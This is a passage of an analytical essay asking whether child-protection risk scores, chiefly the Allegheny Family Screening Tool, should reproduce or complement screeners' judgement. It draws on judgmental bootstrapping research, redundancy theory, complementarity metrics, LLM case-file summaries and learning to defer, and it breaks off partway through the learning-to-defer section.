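# Should a Public Risk Score Duplicate or Complement the Official Who Uses It?

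## The choice between two kinds of score, and three meanings of alignment

A child protection hotline takes reports of suspected abuse or neglect from teachers, doctors, relatives and neighbours. An official called a screener must decide, often within minutes, whether an investigator should visit the family. Some agencies now give the screener a risk score, a number from a statistical model that estimates how likely some later event is in that case. Police forces, courts and employment services also use risk scores. In each setting, the public official who decides the individual case, here called the frontline worker, sees the score before deciding.

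An agency that commissions a risk score can ask for one that reproduces what its workers would conclude, or for one that gives them information they would otherwise miss. "Alignment" can describe either. It is easier to see why with a real example, and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool is unusually well documented. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has 1.2 million people and includes Pittsburgh, has used the tool since August 2016.

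### How the Allegheny tool works

Pennsylvania law sorts reports into two classes. If a report alleges abuse or severe neglect, the county must start an investigation within 24 hours, and the screener has no discretion. Other reports, such as those about neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, go to the screener, who may "screen in" the report for investigation or "screen it out". The score is used only for these discretionary reports, which made up roughly four fifths of all reports in 2015.

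Before the tool arrived, screeners could already open the county's Data Warehouse, which links records from child welfare, jails, courts and health services. But according to *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023), they lacked guidance on how to weigh this information, and the county could not tell whether they had looked at it. An older county web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services), says that, as a result, screeners screened out 27% of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48% of the lowest-risk cases. The developers' own table, in *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2017), gives 25% and 24% for what look like the same two quantities. Because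 that table uses the model's own scores to define which cases are high risk, its percentages measure how far screeners' decisions differed from the model, not how often screeners were wrong.

With the tool in place, the screener writes down the allegation, looks up the people named in the report and enters her own ratings of risk and safety before she runs the model. For each child, the model estimates the chance that, if the county investigates, a court will order the child's removal from home within two years. It uses the records of everyone on the report, including siblings, parents, the alleged perpetrator and other adults in the household. Those records include earlier child welfare reports, jail bookings, juvenile probation and behavioural health services. The software converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20, with 20 marking the riskiest five per cent. If there are several children,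 the screener sees only the highest score. A supervisor then reviews her recommendation.

The county has added protocols at the two ends of the scale. When a report meets the conditions for one, the screen shows "high-risk protocol" or "low-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software screens the report in or out by default. A supervisor can override the default, which means deciding against what the score suggests. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) describes overrides as frequent under both protocols. Reports outside the protocols come with a number and no recommendation.

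The tool has gone through three versions, and a finding about one does not automatically carry over to the next.

| Version | Launched | Event the model predicts | Changes in the data | Default rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2016 | Removal from home, and a new report after a screen-out; the screener sees whichever score is higher | Includes public benefit records; leaves out the current allegation | "Mandatory" screen-in for the highest removal scores, subject to a supervisor's override |
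| 2 | November 2018 | Removal only | Adds birth records and the current allegation; drops public benefits | High-risk: score above 17 and a child aged 16 or under. Low-risk: score below 11 and every child 12 or over |
| 3 | July 2019 | Removal only | Adds new data elements and re-estimates the weights | High-risk rule unchanged. From October 2019, low-risk: score of 12 or less and every child 7 or over |

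The largest changes came with version 2. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, explain that a high repeat-report score could simply reflect a custody dispute in which relatives kept phoning about the same issue. Cases with high repeat-report scores also did not strike screeners as ones to investigate. The new model was a LASSO regression, a method that discards weak predictors, and it kept 126 of the 451 available variables. Given a random child whom a court later removed and a random child who stayed at home, the model gives the removed child the higher score about 76% of the time.

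The documents disagree on a few points. The age limit in the high-risk protocol is "16 or under" in most of them but "younger than 16" in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' April 2024 account. According to Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, a supervisor overrides both protocols, but Rittenhouse and colleagues write that a screener can screen in a low-risk report without a supervisor's approval.

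Who does not see the score matters more, because a score that stayed with the case could influence everything after the first decision. According to the county's 2024 account, once somebody has decided to investigate, neither the investigator nor any caseworker ever sees the score. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince report that around 2018 the county gave the score to its field-screening unit, whose staff visit some families before the decision to investigate. They also report that when the tool launched, the county's offices adopted a "one caseworker" model, in which the worker who screened a report in kept the case for investigation. That model is hard to reconcile with a clean separation between the people who see the score and those who investigate, and with the statement by Rittenhouse and colleagues that a different caseworker investigates.

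At the end of October 2026, the county's web page, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, described the tool in the present tense as a support for screeners and supervisors, which suggests it was still in use. The page gave no version number, but Version 3 was the most recent when Rittenhouse and colleagues wrote in June 2023. The page also described the score as an estimate of the likelihood of "harm" within two years, whereas the technical papers describe a narrower prediction, removal from home.

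### A score that mirrors and a score that complements

A mirroring score is designed to reproduce the judgement that frontline workers would reach themselves. To make one for a hotline, an agency would collect its past reports, mark each as screened in or out, and fit a model to those marks. These reports are the training data, the examples from which the model learns which features go with which result. A complementary score is designed to give workers information they do not have or would not take into account. To make one, the agency fits the model to something other than workers' past decisions, gives it records that workers do not read, or does both.

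Allegheny's developers wanted the score to complement screeners' judgment. They borrowed the reasoning from hospitals, where a score for the long-term risk of readmission can prompt a doctor to look past the immediate crisis. The developers argued that screeners concentrate on the allegation in front of them, so the model should estimate long-term risk. They also wanted to avoid, in their words, "simply re-producing past decisions made by hotline screening staff".

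They could not avoid it entirely. The ideal training data would follow children whom no agency had touched after the first report. No such data exist, because the county had investigated about half the children in its files, and those investigations partly determined what happened to them next. Deaths and near-deaths would have been an objective outcome to predict, but the developers found only 21 children in almost five years who had been reported more than 50 days before such an event. They settled mainly on placement in foster care. This is a proxy, a recorded event that a model predicts in place of the unrecorded outcome that matters. Critics dispute whether it is a good one, since placement is itself an action of the child protection system.

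The tool's builders meant it to complement the screener, but it predicts a later decision by the same system. Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped build the tool, write that the score uses only information the screener can already access, though she may lack the time to read it or not know what to make of it. So whether the score duplicates the screener depends on what "duplicate" means.

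### Three ways to duplicate a worker

A score can use the same information as the worker, reproduce the same decisions, or answer the same question. It can do one of these without another, as an invented report shows.

Suppose a teacher calls about an eight-year-old boy who has come to school hungry three days in a row and whose mother seemed drunk at the gate. The screener looks up the mother, finds only one earlier report, and decides that someone should visit this week.

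The first score she might receive comes from a model that uses exactly the information she has already read, which is the type of allegation, the one earlier report and the otherwise empty file. The model predicts removal within two years and gives the boy a 5. But she wants to know whether he needs a visit now, and a hungry child may well need one even if he is very unlikely to enter foster care, so she can believe the score and still send an investigator.

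Suppose instead that the model also has the records of the mother's new partner, whose name the screener never searched. He has several jail bookings, and the score is 17. The screener and the score both point to a visit, but for entirely different reasons. An auditor who counted matching decisions would classify this as duplication, even though the score is based on facts the screener didn't have.

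A third model might predict what she is trying to judge, whether a visit this week would find a child in need of help. It might use attendance and clinic records that she cannot open. The boy has not missed a day of school, and a nurse who examined him last month found nothing wrong, so the score is low. The score addresses the same question as her judgment, but it is based on information she doesn't have and suggests the opposite decision.

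A mirroring score, by definition, aims at the same decisions as the worker, but it need not use the same information. A model might match most screening decisions from the caller's occupation and the child's age, without any of the details that moved the screener. A complementary score can add new information, address a different question, or, as in Allegheny, use records that the worker could have read but did not. This last possibility makes it harder to define overlap, the share of the score's information that the worker already has. Overlap in Allegheny is close to total if it includes everything the worker could open, but it may be quite small on a busy day if it includes only what the worker has read and weighed.

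### Three senses of alignment

"Alignment" between a worker and a score has at least three meanings, and they overlap only partly with the three kinds of duplication.

**Decision agreement** is how often the worker's decision matches what the score suggests. It can be measured only when the score suggests a decision. Vaithianathan and colleagues report that when the county introduced its protocols in version 2, 24% of referrals fell under the high-risk protocol and 4% under the low-risk one. The other 72% had a score but no recommendation. For these, somebody has to choose a cut-off before we can say whether a screener who dismisses a referral that scored 13 agrees with the score, and the agreement rate will change with the cut-off.

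Agreement is also different from influence. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince retrospectively calculated scores for discretionary reports from before the tool was introduced. Of those that would have been classed as high-risk, screeners had sent 51% to investigation without seeing a score. After late 2019, they sent 82%. A study of only the later period would overstate the tool's influence by counting agreement that already existed. Part of the rise may come from the default setting, since a protocol can raise agreement without the screener learning anything, and other policies changed in the same years.

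*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) uses the verb "align" in a way that mixes agreement with influence. The study, which draws on verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, found that they were unlikely to change their decisions to align with the scores. This finding is about movement towards the scores and doesn't show how often caseworkers and scores had agreed from the start.

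**Shared target** means that the score predicts what the decision is supposed to depend on. According to the developers, a hotline decision depends on whether abuse or neglect has occurred and how likely future harm is if nobody acts. Removal within two years of an investigation is related to these but plainly different. The repeat-report model in version 1 shows the problem more clearly. It could have predicted every repeat report correctly and still put a custody quarrel at the top of the scale. The county had to change what the model predicted, because better accuracy would not have fixed this.

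**Confidence alignment** means that the score's stated confidence relates to the worker's own confidence in a way that lets the worker judge when to trust the score. One way to make this exact is to let *c* be how sure the screener is that a report warrants investigation, *s* the score, and *Y* = 1 if the report does warrant it. Then P(*Y* = 1 | *c*, *s*) must never fall when *c* or *s* rises and the other stays fixed. For example, if two reports worry the screener equally, the one with the higher score should be at least as likely to warrant investigation.

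A score can be accurate on average and still fail this test. Suppose 200 reports have a score of 18 and 60 of them warrant investigation, so a score of 18 correctly indicates a 30% chance. The screener is calm about 100 of these reports and alarmed about the other 100, but 45 of the calm cases warrant investigation and only 15 of the alarming ones do, perhaps because feuding relatives produce both dramatic phone calls and thick files. A screener who follows the natural rule of investigating when a report is alarming and its score is high will send investigators to the half where fewer cases warrant it.

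The Allegheny display gives the screener little information. The score, from 1 to 20, is a rank, but a 20 is easy to misread as near-certainty. In the data behind version 1, only about 22% of the children in the mandatory screen-in class, the riskiest quarter or so of referrals, entered foster care within two years, compared with just under 2% in the lowest class. Under the protocols, the screener does not see even the rank, so she has the least detailed information in the cases where the software's recommendation is strongest.

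A county council that asks for an "aligned" score has therefore not specified which kind of alignment it wants. If it means decision agreement, the developers can fit the model to past screening decisions or add more defaults. If it means a shared target, they have to find a better event to predict. If it means confidence alignment, screeners would have to record how sure they are before they see the score, and someone would then have to check both their confidence and the score against what happened. Allegheny's routine comes close to collecting those confidence records, because screeners enter their own ratings first.

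Increasing one kind of alignment can reduce another. A score that perfectly reproduced each screener's judgments would always agree with her and change no decisions. A score that has the same target as the screener but uses information she lacks will contradict her in some of the cases where it is most useful, and a supervisor who watches only the agreement rate will count those cases against it. Vaithianathan and colleagues thought the first version might have lost credibility with screeners because it left out the allegation, which screeners had long relied on heavily. Adding the allegation in version 2 plausibly brought the score closer to the screeners' way of thinking, but it also gave the model the one piece of information that every screener was certain to have already.

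## The case for a score that mirrors frontline judgement

The best argument for paying for a score that repeats what the screener would have concluded anyway comes from psychologists who fitted statistical models to people's judgements. They found that the models often predicted events better than the people did, even though the models contained no information about how any case had turned out.

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) introduces the idea with a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who judges from a phone call how likely the caller is to attempt suicide. He seldom learns what happened next, so nobody can fit a model to the outcomes. But he can record his judgements, along with the facts he had about each caller, such as earlier attempts and access to a weapon. A linear regression then estimates his policy, which is the set of weights on those facts that best reproduces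 his judgements. The model applies these weights identically to every caller, whereas he gets tired, bored or ill and would rate the same caller differently on another day. This variation is noise, unrelated to the case, and can only make him less accurate. Psychologists call replacing a judge with a model of the judge "judgmental bootstrapping", which is unrelated to the resampling method that statisticians call bootstrapping.

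### How a copy can beat the original

Suppose the psychologist's policy, applied perfectly, would correlate 0.50 with the outcome. Suppose also that the policy accounts for 64% of the variance in his ratings and noise for the other 36%. His ratings then correlate √0.64 = 0.80 with his own policy. Because the noise is unrelated to the outcome, his ratings correlate 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40 with the outcome. The model applies the same policy without the noise, so its scores correlate 0.50 with the outcome.

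This assumes that everything the model drops is noise. Goldberg's equation leaves that open, and in slightly simplified form it reads:

judge's accuracy = *v* × *R* + *q* × √(1 − *R*²)

Here *v* is the correlation between the policy and the outcome, which is also the model's accuracy. *R* is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the model's, and *q* is the correlation between the outcome and the part of the judge's ratings that the model does not reproduce. In the example, *v* is 0.50, *R* is 0.80 and *q* is zero. If *q* is large enough, the judge is more accurate than the model.

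Goldberg tested whether models of psychologists' judgements outperform the psychologists themselves. He used a study in which 29 clinical psychologists had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients, based on the 11 scores that each of 861 patients had received on a personality questionnaire. Goldberg's models of each psychologist's ratings had a reliable but small advantage. The average psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the actual diagnosis and the average model's 0.31, and 25 of the 29 models beat the psychologist they were based on. When Goldberg built the models on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the model still won 72% of the time.

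Dawes wrote in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that he knew of only one published exception to the finding that models beat the people whose judgements they copy. Libby had asked 43 bank loan officers which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and the models of their judgements classified 72% correctly. Goldberg then rescaled the financial ratios, many of which had very lopsided distributions, and rebuilt the models. After that, 72% of the models beat the officers they copied. Whether a model beats the person it copies can evidently depend on how its inputs are prepared.

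Later reviews mostly agree that models of judges predict better than the judges themselves. Across 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, found an average correlation with the outcome of 0.55 for judges and 0.64 for models of them. They derived the second figure from the equation and warn that only a test on new cases can establish it. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, included only tasks that resemble real decisions and give judges no feedback. Across 52 such tasks, the average gain from using the model was 0.07, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.13. They count 42 tasks in which the model did better, but their own table lists 35 gains, 6 ties and 11 losses.

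The benefit for experienced workers is less clear. Kaufmann and Wittmann found an average gain of 0.12 for novices and only 0.03 for experts, with an interval that includes zero. When they corrected for measurement error and similar problems, using a smaller set of tasks, the overall gain rose to 0.23 and experts gained slightly more than novices. The tasks closest to frontline public work showed little or no gain. The gain was 0.03 when five social workers predicted which psychiatric inpatients would become violent within a week of admission, and zero when 18 prison psychologists and case managers predicted violence among new inmates.

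### Reasons besides accuracy

A mirroring score can be built from past screening decisions, which exist for every report, so it needs no record of outcomes. This matters in child protection, where Allegheny's developers had to settle for a proxy outcome. But Goldberg recommended bootstrapping only where acceptable outcome data are lacking. Where such data exist, he thought a formula fitted to them should replace the judge's predictions altogether. In his own data, a simple formula of that sort reached 0.44, compared with 0.31 for the typical model of a judge. The accuracy argument for a mirroring score is therefore strongest where an agency has no outcome measure it trusts.

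Workers are also more likely to recognise the reasoning behind a score that mirrors their own judgement. Dawes reports that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor, Michigan, tried Goldberg's diagnostic formula and dropped it because it made "obvious errors", even though neither Dawes nor Goldberg knew of any clinician who did better. Screeners had a similar problem with Allegheny's repeat-report score. A mirroring score should surprise staff less, because it weighs familiar facts in roughly the way they do, but they may also trust it more than they should.

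A mirroring score also takes its weights from the practice of trained people, so it reflects their standards, and a screener can defend her decision in the terms of her profession. A model fitted to outcomes gives weight to anything that predicts them, including facts that a social worker would consider improper or irrelevant.

A formula can apply standards set by the people responsible for a decision, as a dispute in Denver shows. In 1974 the city's police wanted a new type of bullet, and civil liberties groups objected. Researchers asked policymakers which considerations mattered and had ballistics experts rate each bullet on them. As Dawes tells it, the policymakers could not agree on how much each consideration should count, so the researchers weighted them equally and found a bullet that the city council and the other parties accepted. The researchers built the formula from what policymakers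 said mattered, not from anyone's past decisions. This difference matters for a hotline, because screeners' past decisions, perhaps made under pressure from a full caseload, may not have met their professional standards.

### Noise, or something the worker knew

The accuracy argument depends on what the model drops. Goldberg's psychologists never met the patients. They had the same 11 scores as the model, so apart from unusual patterns in those scores, they knew nothing that the model lacked. A hotline screener, by contrast, hears the caller hesitate, asks a follow-up question and notices that the story has changed. If nobody enters this information in a field that the model uses, it ends up with her tiredness in the 36% of variation that the recorded facts do not explain, and a regression cannot separate the two.

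A little private knowledge is enough to cancel the model's advantage. In the worked example, the screener's accuracy is 0.40 + 0.60 × *q*, where *q* measures how strongly the part of her judgement that looks random is related to the outcome. Her accuracy matches the model's 0.50 when *q* is about 0.17, so even with that weak a relation, replacing her with a model of her judgement would not improve accuracy.

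Karelaia and Hogarth conclude that the gain from removing a judge's inconsistency generally exceeds the loss from discarding her idiosyncratic knowledge. They measure that knowledge by the correlation between the errors of a model of the judge and the errors of a linear model of the outcome, which averages only 0.05. However, many laboratory papers did not report this correlation, and for those they assumed it was zero. That was reasonable given how the experimenters had constructed the tasks, but it is weak evidence about a hotline. The average was 0.13 where judges had to find or interpret the information themselves, compared with 0.03 where experimenters gave it to them. For experts it was 0.17. Putting the experts' averages into the full equation gives, very roughly, a gain of 0.09 from consistency and a loss of 0.06 from discarded knowledge. A screener is often experienced and collects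 some of her own information, so most of the claimed improvement could disappear in her case.

There is more direct evidence that child protection data leave out things workers know. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* compares caseworkers' written notes on 2,000 cases in Washington State with the numerical risk forms they also completed. The form recorded no risk in 31.5% of cases where the notes described an unsafe home, and in 27% of cases where they described economic hardship. The same caseworkers produced both records, so these are not disagreements between a person and a machine, and some may have arisen because the worker wrote the notes at a different time. Still, a mirroring model that used only the form would treat a decision prompted by the notes as noise.

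Before buying anything, an agency could test whether the variation in a screener's ratings that her policy doesn't explain is noise. It could give her the same cases twice, some months apart, and correlate the two sets of ratings. In the worked example, the correlation will be 0.64 if everything outside the policy is noise. If it is 0.80, then 16 of the 36 percentage points of variance outside the policy are stable. They reflect either real knowledge or a fixed quirk, and the agency would need outcome data to tell which. Goldberg reports that in many studies simple regressions predicted judges about as well as the judges' own reliability allowed, which suggests that the remainder was mostly noise. But those judges worked from facts that someone had already turned into numbers. For a hotline, the agency would need to use recorded calls, because a written summary removes much of what a screener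 might be responding to.

Defenders of mirroring can reasonably reply that a public risk score does not replace the worker. Suppose the screener puts her rating and the model's on the same scale and averages them. In the example, the average gives her policy three times the weight of everything else in her rating, so its accuracy is (3 × 0.50 + *q*) / √10, where *q* is the accuracy of everything else. If the rest is pure noise, her accuracy rises from 0.40 to 0.47. If *q* is 0.17, she and the model each have an accuracy of 0.50, and the average reaches 0.53. A score with no new information can therefore help even a worker who knows things that the model does not, as long as she moves towards it without abandoning her own view entirely.

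### The mistakes that survive copying

Averaging does not correct errors in the policy itself. Goldberg quotes a warning from Cronbach and Gleser, who wrote about psychological tests in personnel decisions, that if judges share misconceptions about the evidence, a model of their decisions will weight it wrongly too. Fitting one model to the decisions of a whole office doesn't remove mistaken beliefs that everyone there holds, but it does reduce the effect of personal quirks, which partly cancel out. When Goldberg pooled the ratings of all 29 psychologists, the correlation with the diagnosis rose to 0.35, and a model of the pooled ratings reached 0.33, still better than the typical psychologist's 0.28.

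Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded the features they saw and then rated the severity of the disease. The ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but the recorded features did predict survival when a researcher fitted a regression to the survival times. Kaufmann and Wittmann's table includes what appears to be the same study, and models of the three pathologists' judgements did no better than the pathologists themselves (the difference was −0.01). The doctors recorded useful features but combined them poorly, and models that copied their judgements kept that error.

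In child protection, the obvious worry is that a risk score will reproduce workers' impressions of parents. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* also fits a model to the overall level of risk on the Washington form, which is close to building a mirroring score. The factor with the largest positive weight was the parent's cooperation with the agency. Cooperation may have some bearing on safety, but the rating also depends on how well the worker and the parent got along, and it measures how the parent reacted to the agency's help rather than whether the help did any good.

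Dawes also questions whether bootstrapping works because it distils a judge's expertise. If it does, the judge's weights should predict better than random ones. He and his colleague Corrigan tested this by choosing the size of each weight at random and fixing only its direction, so that, for example, higher test scores always counted in a student's favour. They also tried giving every factor the same weight. The results below are average correlations with the true outcome.

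| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from questionnaire scores | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, predicted by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same, predicted by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
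| Value of shapes under an experimenter's rule | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The models beat the judges in every row, but random weights did about as well as the models, and equal weights did better. The experts' useful contribution seems to have been choosing the facts and deciding whether each one raises or lowers the score. If that holds for hotlines, an agency could ask its screeners which facts matter and add them up with equal weights, without modelling any past decisions.

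This weakens the claim that a mirroring score captures professional skill, but not the claim about noise, since equal weights are also perfectly consistent. Someone who still prefers to copy past decisions can point out that a simple model makes its weights visible. An agency that discovers how heavily its staff penalise uncooperative parents can reduce that weight in the model and discuss it with the staff, which it cannot do if the weight exists only in people's heads. But once the agency changes the weights, the score no longer mirrors its workers exactly, and the agency needs evidence from outside their decisions to judge how large the changes should be.

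### A fail-safe, and why an exact copy cannot be one

A mirroring score might also be useful as an alarm. Oh (2020), in *An Ethical and Technical Evaluation of the Use of Machine Learning Models*, describes a model that doctors use when deciding whether to implant a mechanical heart pump, an operation that many patients do not survive for long. The model interrupts the decision only when its assessment differs from the doctor's, so that she can check whether she has missed something. Oh calls this a fail-safe and argues that the Allegheny tool could work the same way. Its developers had told screeners that the score should inform their judgement, but not what to do when the two conflicted. A fail-safe would give screeners a clear instruction to reread the file when that happens.

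Oh also sees problems with it. Over time, screeners may start to shape their own ratings around the score they expect. And a bare number doesn't show why the score and the screener disagree, so the screener doesn't know which part of the file to check. Oh would prefer a tool that helps screeners work out how to decide.

Martin Landau, a scholar of public administration, was an early defender of duplication in government. In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), he recalls a flight on which something went wrong with the rudder, but the pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft and landed safely. Landau took this as an example of how redundancy makes a system reliable, and he thought public agencies needed it too. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he argues that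 nobody could detect an error in an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts". On this view, having an official and a score do the same job is not necessarily wasteful.

Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) cites John von Neumann's result that the probability of failure falls exponentially as a system gains redundant parts. If a screener misses one in ten of the reports that need investigation, and a second check independently misses one in ten, together they will miss only one in a hundred.

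The word "independently" is essential. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, gives the example of the DC-10 airliner. Engineers had considered it impossible for its three hydraulic systems to fail together, but they did. The political scientist Scott Sagan, in a passage on the decision-making blog Farnam Street, warns that "independence in theory (or in design) is not necessarily independence in fact". Landau's pilot saved the plane by using something other than the rudder, and a second rudder with the same defect would not have helped him.

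An exact copy of the screener would miss every report that she missed, so the two together would still miss one in ten, and the alarm would never go off. Their agreement might reassure her supervisor, but it would not be evidence that she was right. Goldberg's equation supports the same conclusion, because as *R* approaches 1 the difference between judge and model vanishes, and the model no longer improves accuracy or provides a useful check.

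Defenders of a mirroring score can reply that it leaves out the noise in the official's judgement. Suppose that out of 1,000 reports needing investigation, a screener misses 100, 60 because her policy underrates that type of case and 40 because she was tired or misread the file. A model of her policy would flag most of the 40 and none of the 60. Catching those overlooked children would matter a great deal, and the agency would not need outcome data to do it. Catching the 60 requires a check based on different evidence or a different policy, such as the heart-pump model, which predicts how the patient will fare instead of imitating the doctor.

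The alarm will also sound when the screener departs from her usual policy for a good reason, such as something she hears in the caller's voice. If she only has to look at the file again, she can keep her decision and loses a few minutes to the false alarm.

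## The case for a score that adds what the worker lacks

Supporters of complementary scores start from the reports that the screener's own policy underrates, because a score that copies her will never flag them. The screener hears the present allegation and its context, while a model can weigh years of records that she has no time to read. Supporters argue that because the two use different information, they make different mistakes, so a decision that draws on both can be better than one based on either alone.

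Screeners have context the data lack. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed 12 screeners and supervisors in Allegheny for *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (2022). One screener said that a mother's fourth referral might be the fourth call about the same incident, from people who were sick of her, and that the score would rise anyway. Another remembered a child with serious behavioural health problems who had been treated in a different county. Allegheny's data did not include the treatment, so the score was low, but the office eventually had to screen the report in.

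The records are too long to read during a call. In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) collected casenotes from an agency in the American Midwest. After they removed names, numbers and common words, the notes on each family still averaged 3,299 words, and the longest set had 38,748.

But software that can process a long file may not be able to predict anything from it. Moon and colleagues also trained models to predict which children would not return to their birth parents. The best model using only scores from standard family questionnaires identified one of six such cases (16.7%), and the best using only topics from the casenotes identified five of fourteen (35.7%). These samples are too small to show much about what a model could do with a whole county's records. Allegheny's model does rank children clearly better than chance.

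There is less evidence that the mistakes differ. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) note in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that people and AI systems often make different kinds of errors, but the study they cite is about human and machine vision. For hotlines, the evidence is mostly stories like the two above. The more of the score's information a screener already has, the more her mistakes will coincide with the score's.

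Even if the screener and the score make different mistakes, the conclusion doesn't follow automatically, because somebody still has to work out which one is wrong about each report.

### When worker and score together beat both

The research literature calls the hoped-for result complementarity. Here it is called joint gain, and Ferrario and colleagues give a formal definition. Let *L*(worker) be the loss, or rate of error, when the worker decides alone, *L*(score) the loss from following the score alone, and *L*(team) the loss when the worker decides with the score in front of her. There is a joint gain if

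*L*(team) < min{*L*(worker), *L*(score)}

In other words, the team has to beat whichever of the two is better by itself.

Suppose we later learn the right decision for each of 1,000 reports. The screener alone gets 200 wrong, a loss of 0.20. Investigating only the reports that score above a cut-off gets 180 wrong, a loss of 0.18. Both methods get the same 60 reports wrong. That leaves 140 that only the screener gets wrong and 120 that only the score gets wrong, so they disagree on 260.

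If the screener keeps her decision whenever the score agrees with it, she will make the 60 shared mistakes, so the rest of the team's loss depends on how she settles the 260 disagreements. Tossing a coin would settle half of them correctly and bring the loss to 0.19, which is better than the screener alone but worse than the score alone. A joint gain requires beating both, so she has to settle more than 140 of the disagreements correctly, the number she would get right by always following the score. If she settles 180 correctly, the team's loss is 0.14.

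Suppose instead that the screener and the score have the same two error rates but share 170 mistakes. They then disagree on just 40 reports, and even perfect judgement about which to follow would reduce the loss only to 0.17.

The same definition applies when the losses count some mistakes more than others. An agency could, for example, give a missed case of abuse ten times the weight of an unnecessary visit.

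This test is demanding, and a public agency may not need to pass it. If the law or the agency's policy forbids letting the score decide, the coin toss still improves on what the agency has, with 190 mistakes instead of 200. But the agency should know that keeping a person in charge in this way leads to ten more mistakes than following the score would.

### A summary of the file

The most direct way to give a worker what she lacks is to read the records for her. A language model could condense a family's file to a page without predicting anything. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which caseworkers struggled to find the main issues in dense files, and a study in which homelessness caseworkers valued tools that could summarise their notes.

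Their own experiment tested whether a language model could pick out the relevant entries in a case file, which any such summary requires. They gave Llama 3.1 about 6,000 casenote entries from 100 cases at a large Canadian child welfare agency and asked whether each entry bore on the tasks in the family's service plan. They then compared its answers with their own hand-assigned labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.60 for the shortest cases but only 0.40 and 0.47 for the two groups of longest cases, which are the ones a busy worker would most like to hand over. In the group with the lowest agreement, the model marked 47% of the irrelevant entries as relevant.

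Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and current models are far more capable. A newer model would probably avoid some of its errors, such as failing to recognise a hospital's acronym. Other errors came from ambiguity in the task itself, which a better model would also face. For example, one plan called for the parents to work with a family mediator, but the caseworker had reluctantly ended up mediating between them herself. The researchers could not agree on whether her notes counted as progress until they discussed it with colleagues from the agency.

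A wrong summary is also hard to spot. *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the British public sector, reports second-hand that a social worker asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary "called out something completely different", and if she had not read it, her client might have received the wrong care plan. She could presumably tell because she knew the case. A hotline screener who asks for a summary because she has never opened the file does not have that knowledge. She would need a summary that links each statement to the record behind it, and time to check a few.

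### An aide that gives no verdict

A tool can also give workers a way of thinking about a case and leave the conclusion to them. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, found such a tool at an agency in the American Midwest that serves about 900 families. They observed 55 meetings and interviewed 20 staff over eight months.

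The tool, Seven Essential Ingredients (7ei), guides a team through seven topics related to trauma, such as how past events have affected the child, how well the child regulates emotions and what the caregivers can cope with. The team scores each topic, discusses it and makes a plan, then scores the topics again at later meetings to see whether anything has changed. The agency's leaders refused to combine the seven scores into one index because they expected staff to manipulate a single number. A case manager said that 7ei "helps guide my thought process but doesn't tell me what to do". Of the 20 people interviewed, 17 said 7ei strengthened their professional expertise, though 11 complained that it added to an already heavy workload.

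The same staff disliked CANS, a tool that rates a foster child's needs and strengths. The state also used it to calculate foster parents' pay. When foster parents objected to the amount, caseworkers changed the ratings until the tool produced a higher payment. Eighteen of the 20 staff were frustrated that CANS left them no discretion.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that tools should support workers' discretion rather than replace it. The comparison can't quite establish this, because CANS determined people's income and was required by the state, while the agency had developed 7ei itself. Workers might well have manipulated 7ei too if money had depended on it. 7ei also takes a team and a planning meeting scheduled for 90 minutes, whereas a hotline screener has a few minutes. A version for screeners might be no more than three or four questions that they tend to forget to ask.

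Neither a summary nor an aide of this kind makes a prediction, so there is no *L*(score) to compare with the team's loss. The sensible test for these designs is whether workers decide better with them than without them.

### Learning to defer

In another approach, called learning to defer, the software decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a person, so the worker doesn't have to interpret a score. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), Madras and colleagues presented this in 2018 as a way to improve both the accuracy and the fairness of the combined system.

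Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions together. A classifier makes the prediction, and a "rejector" chooses whether the classifier or the expert should handle the case. Training aims to minimise the errors of the whole system:

system loss = P(software keeps the case and is wrong) + P(software passes the case on and the expert is wrong)

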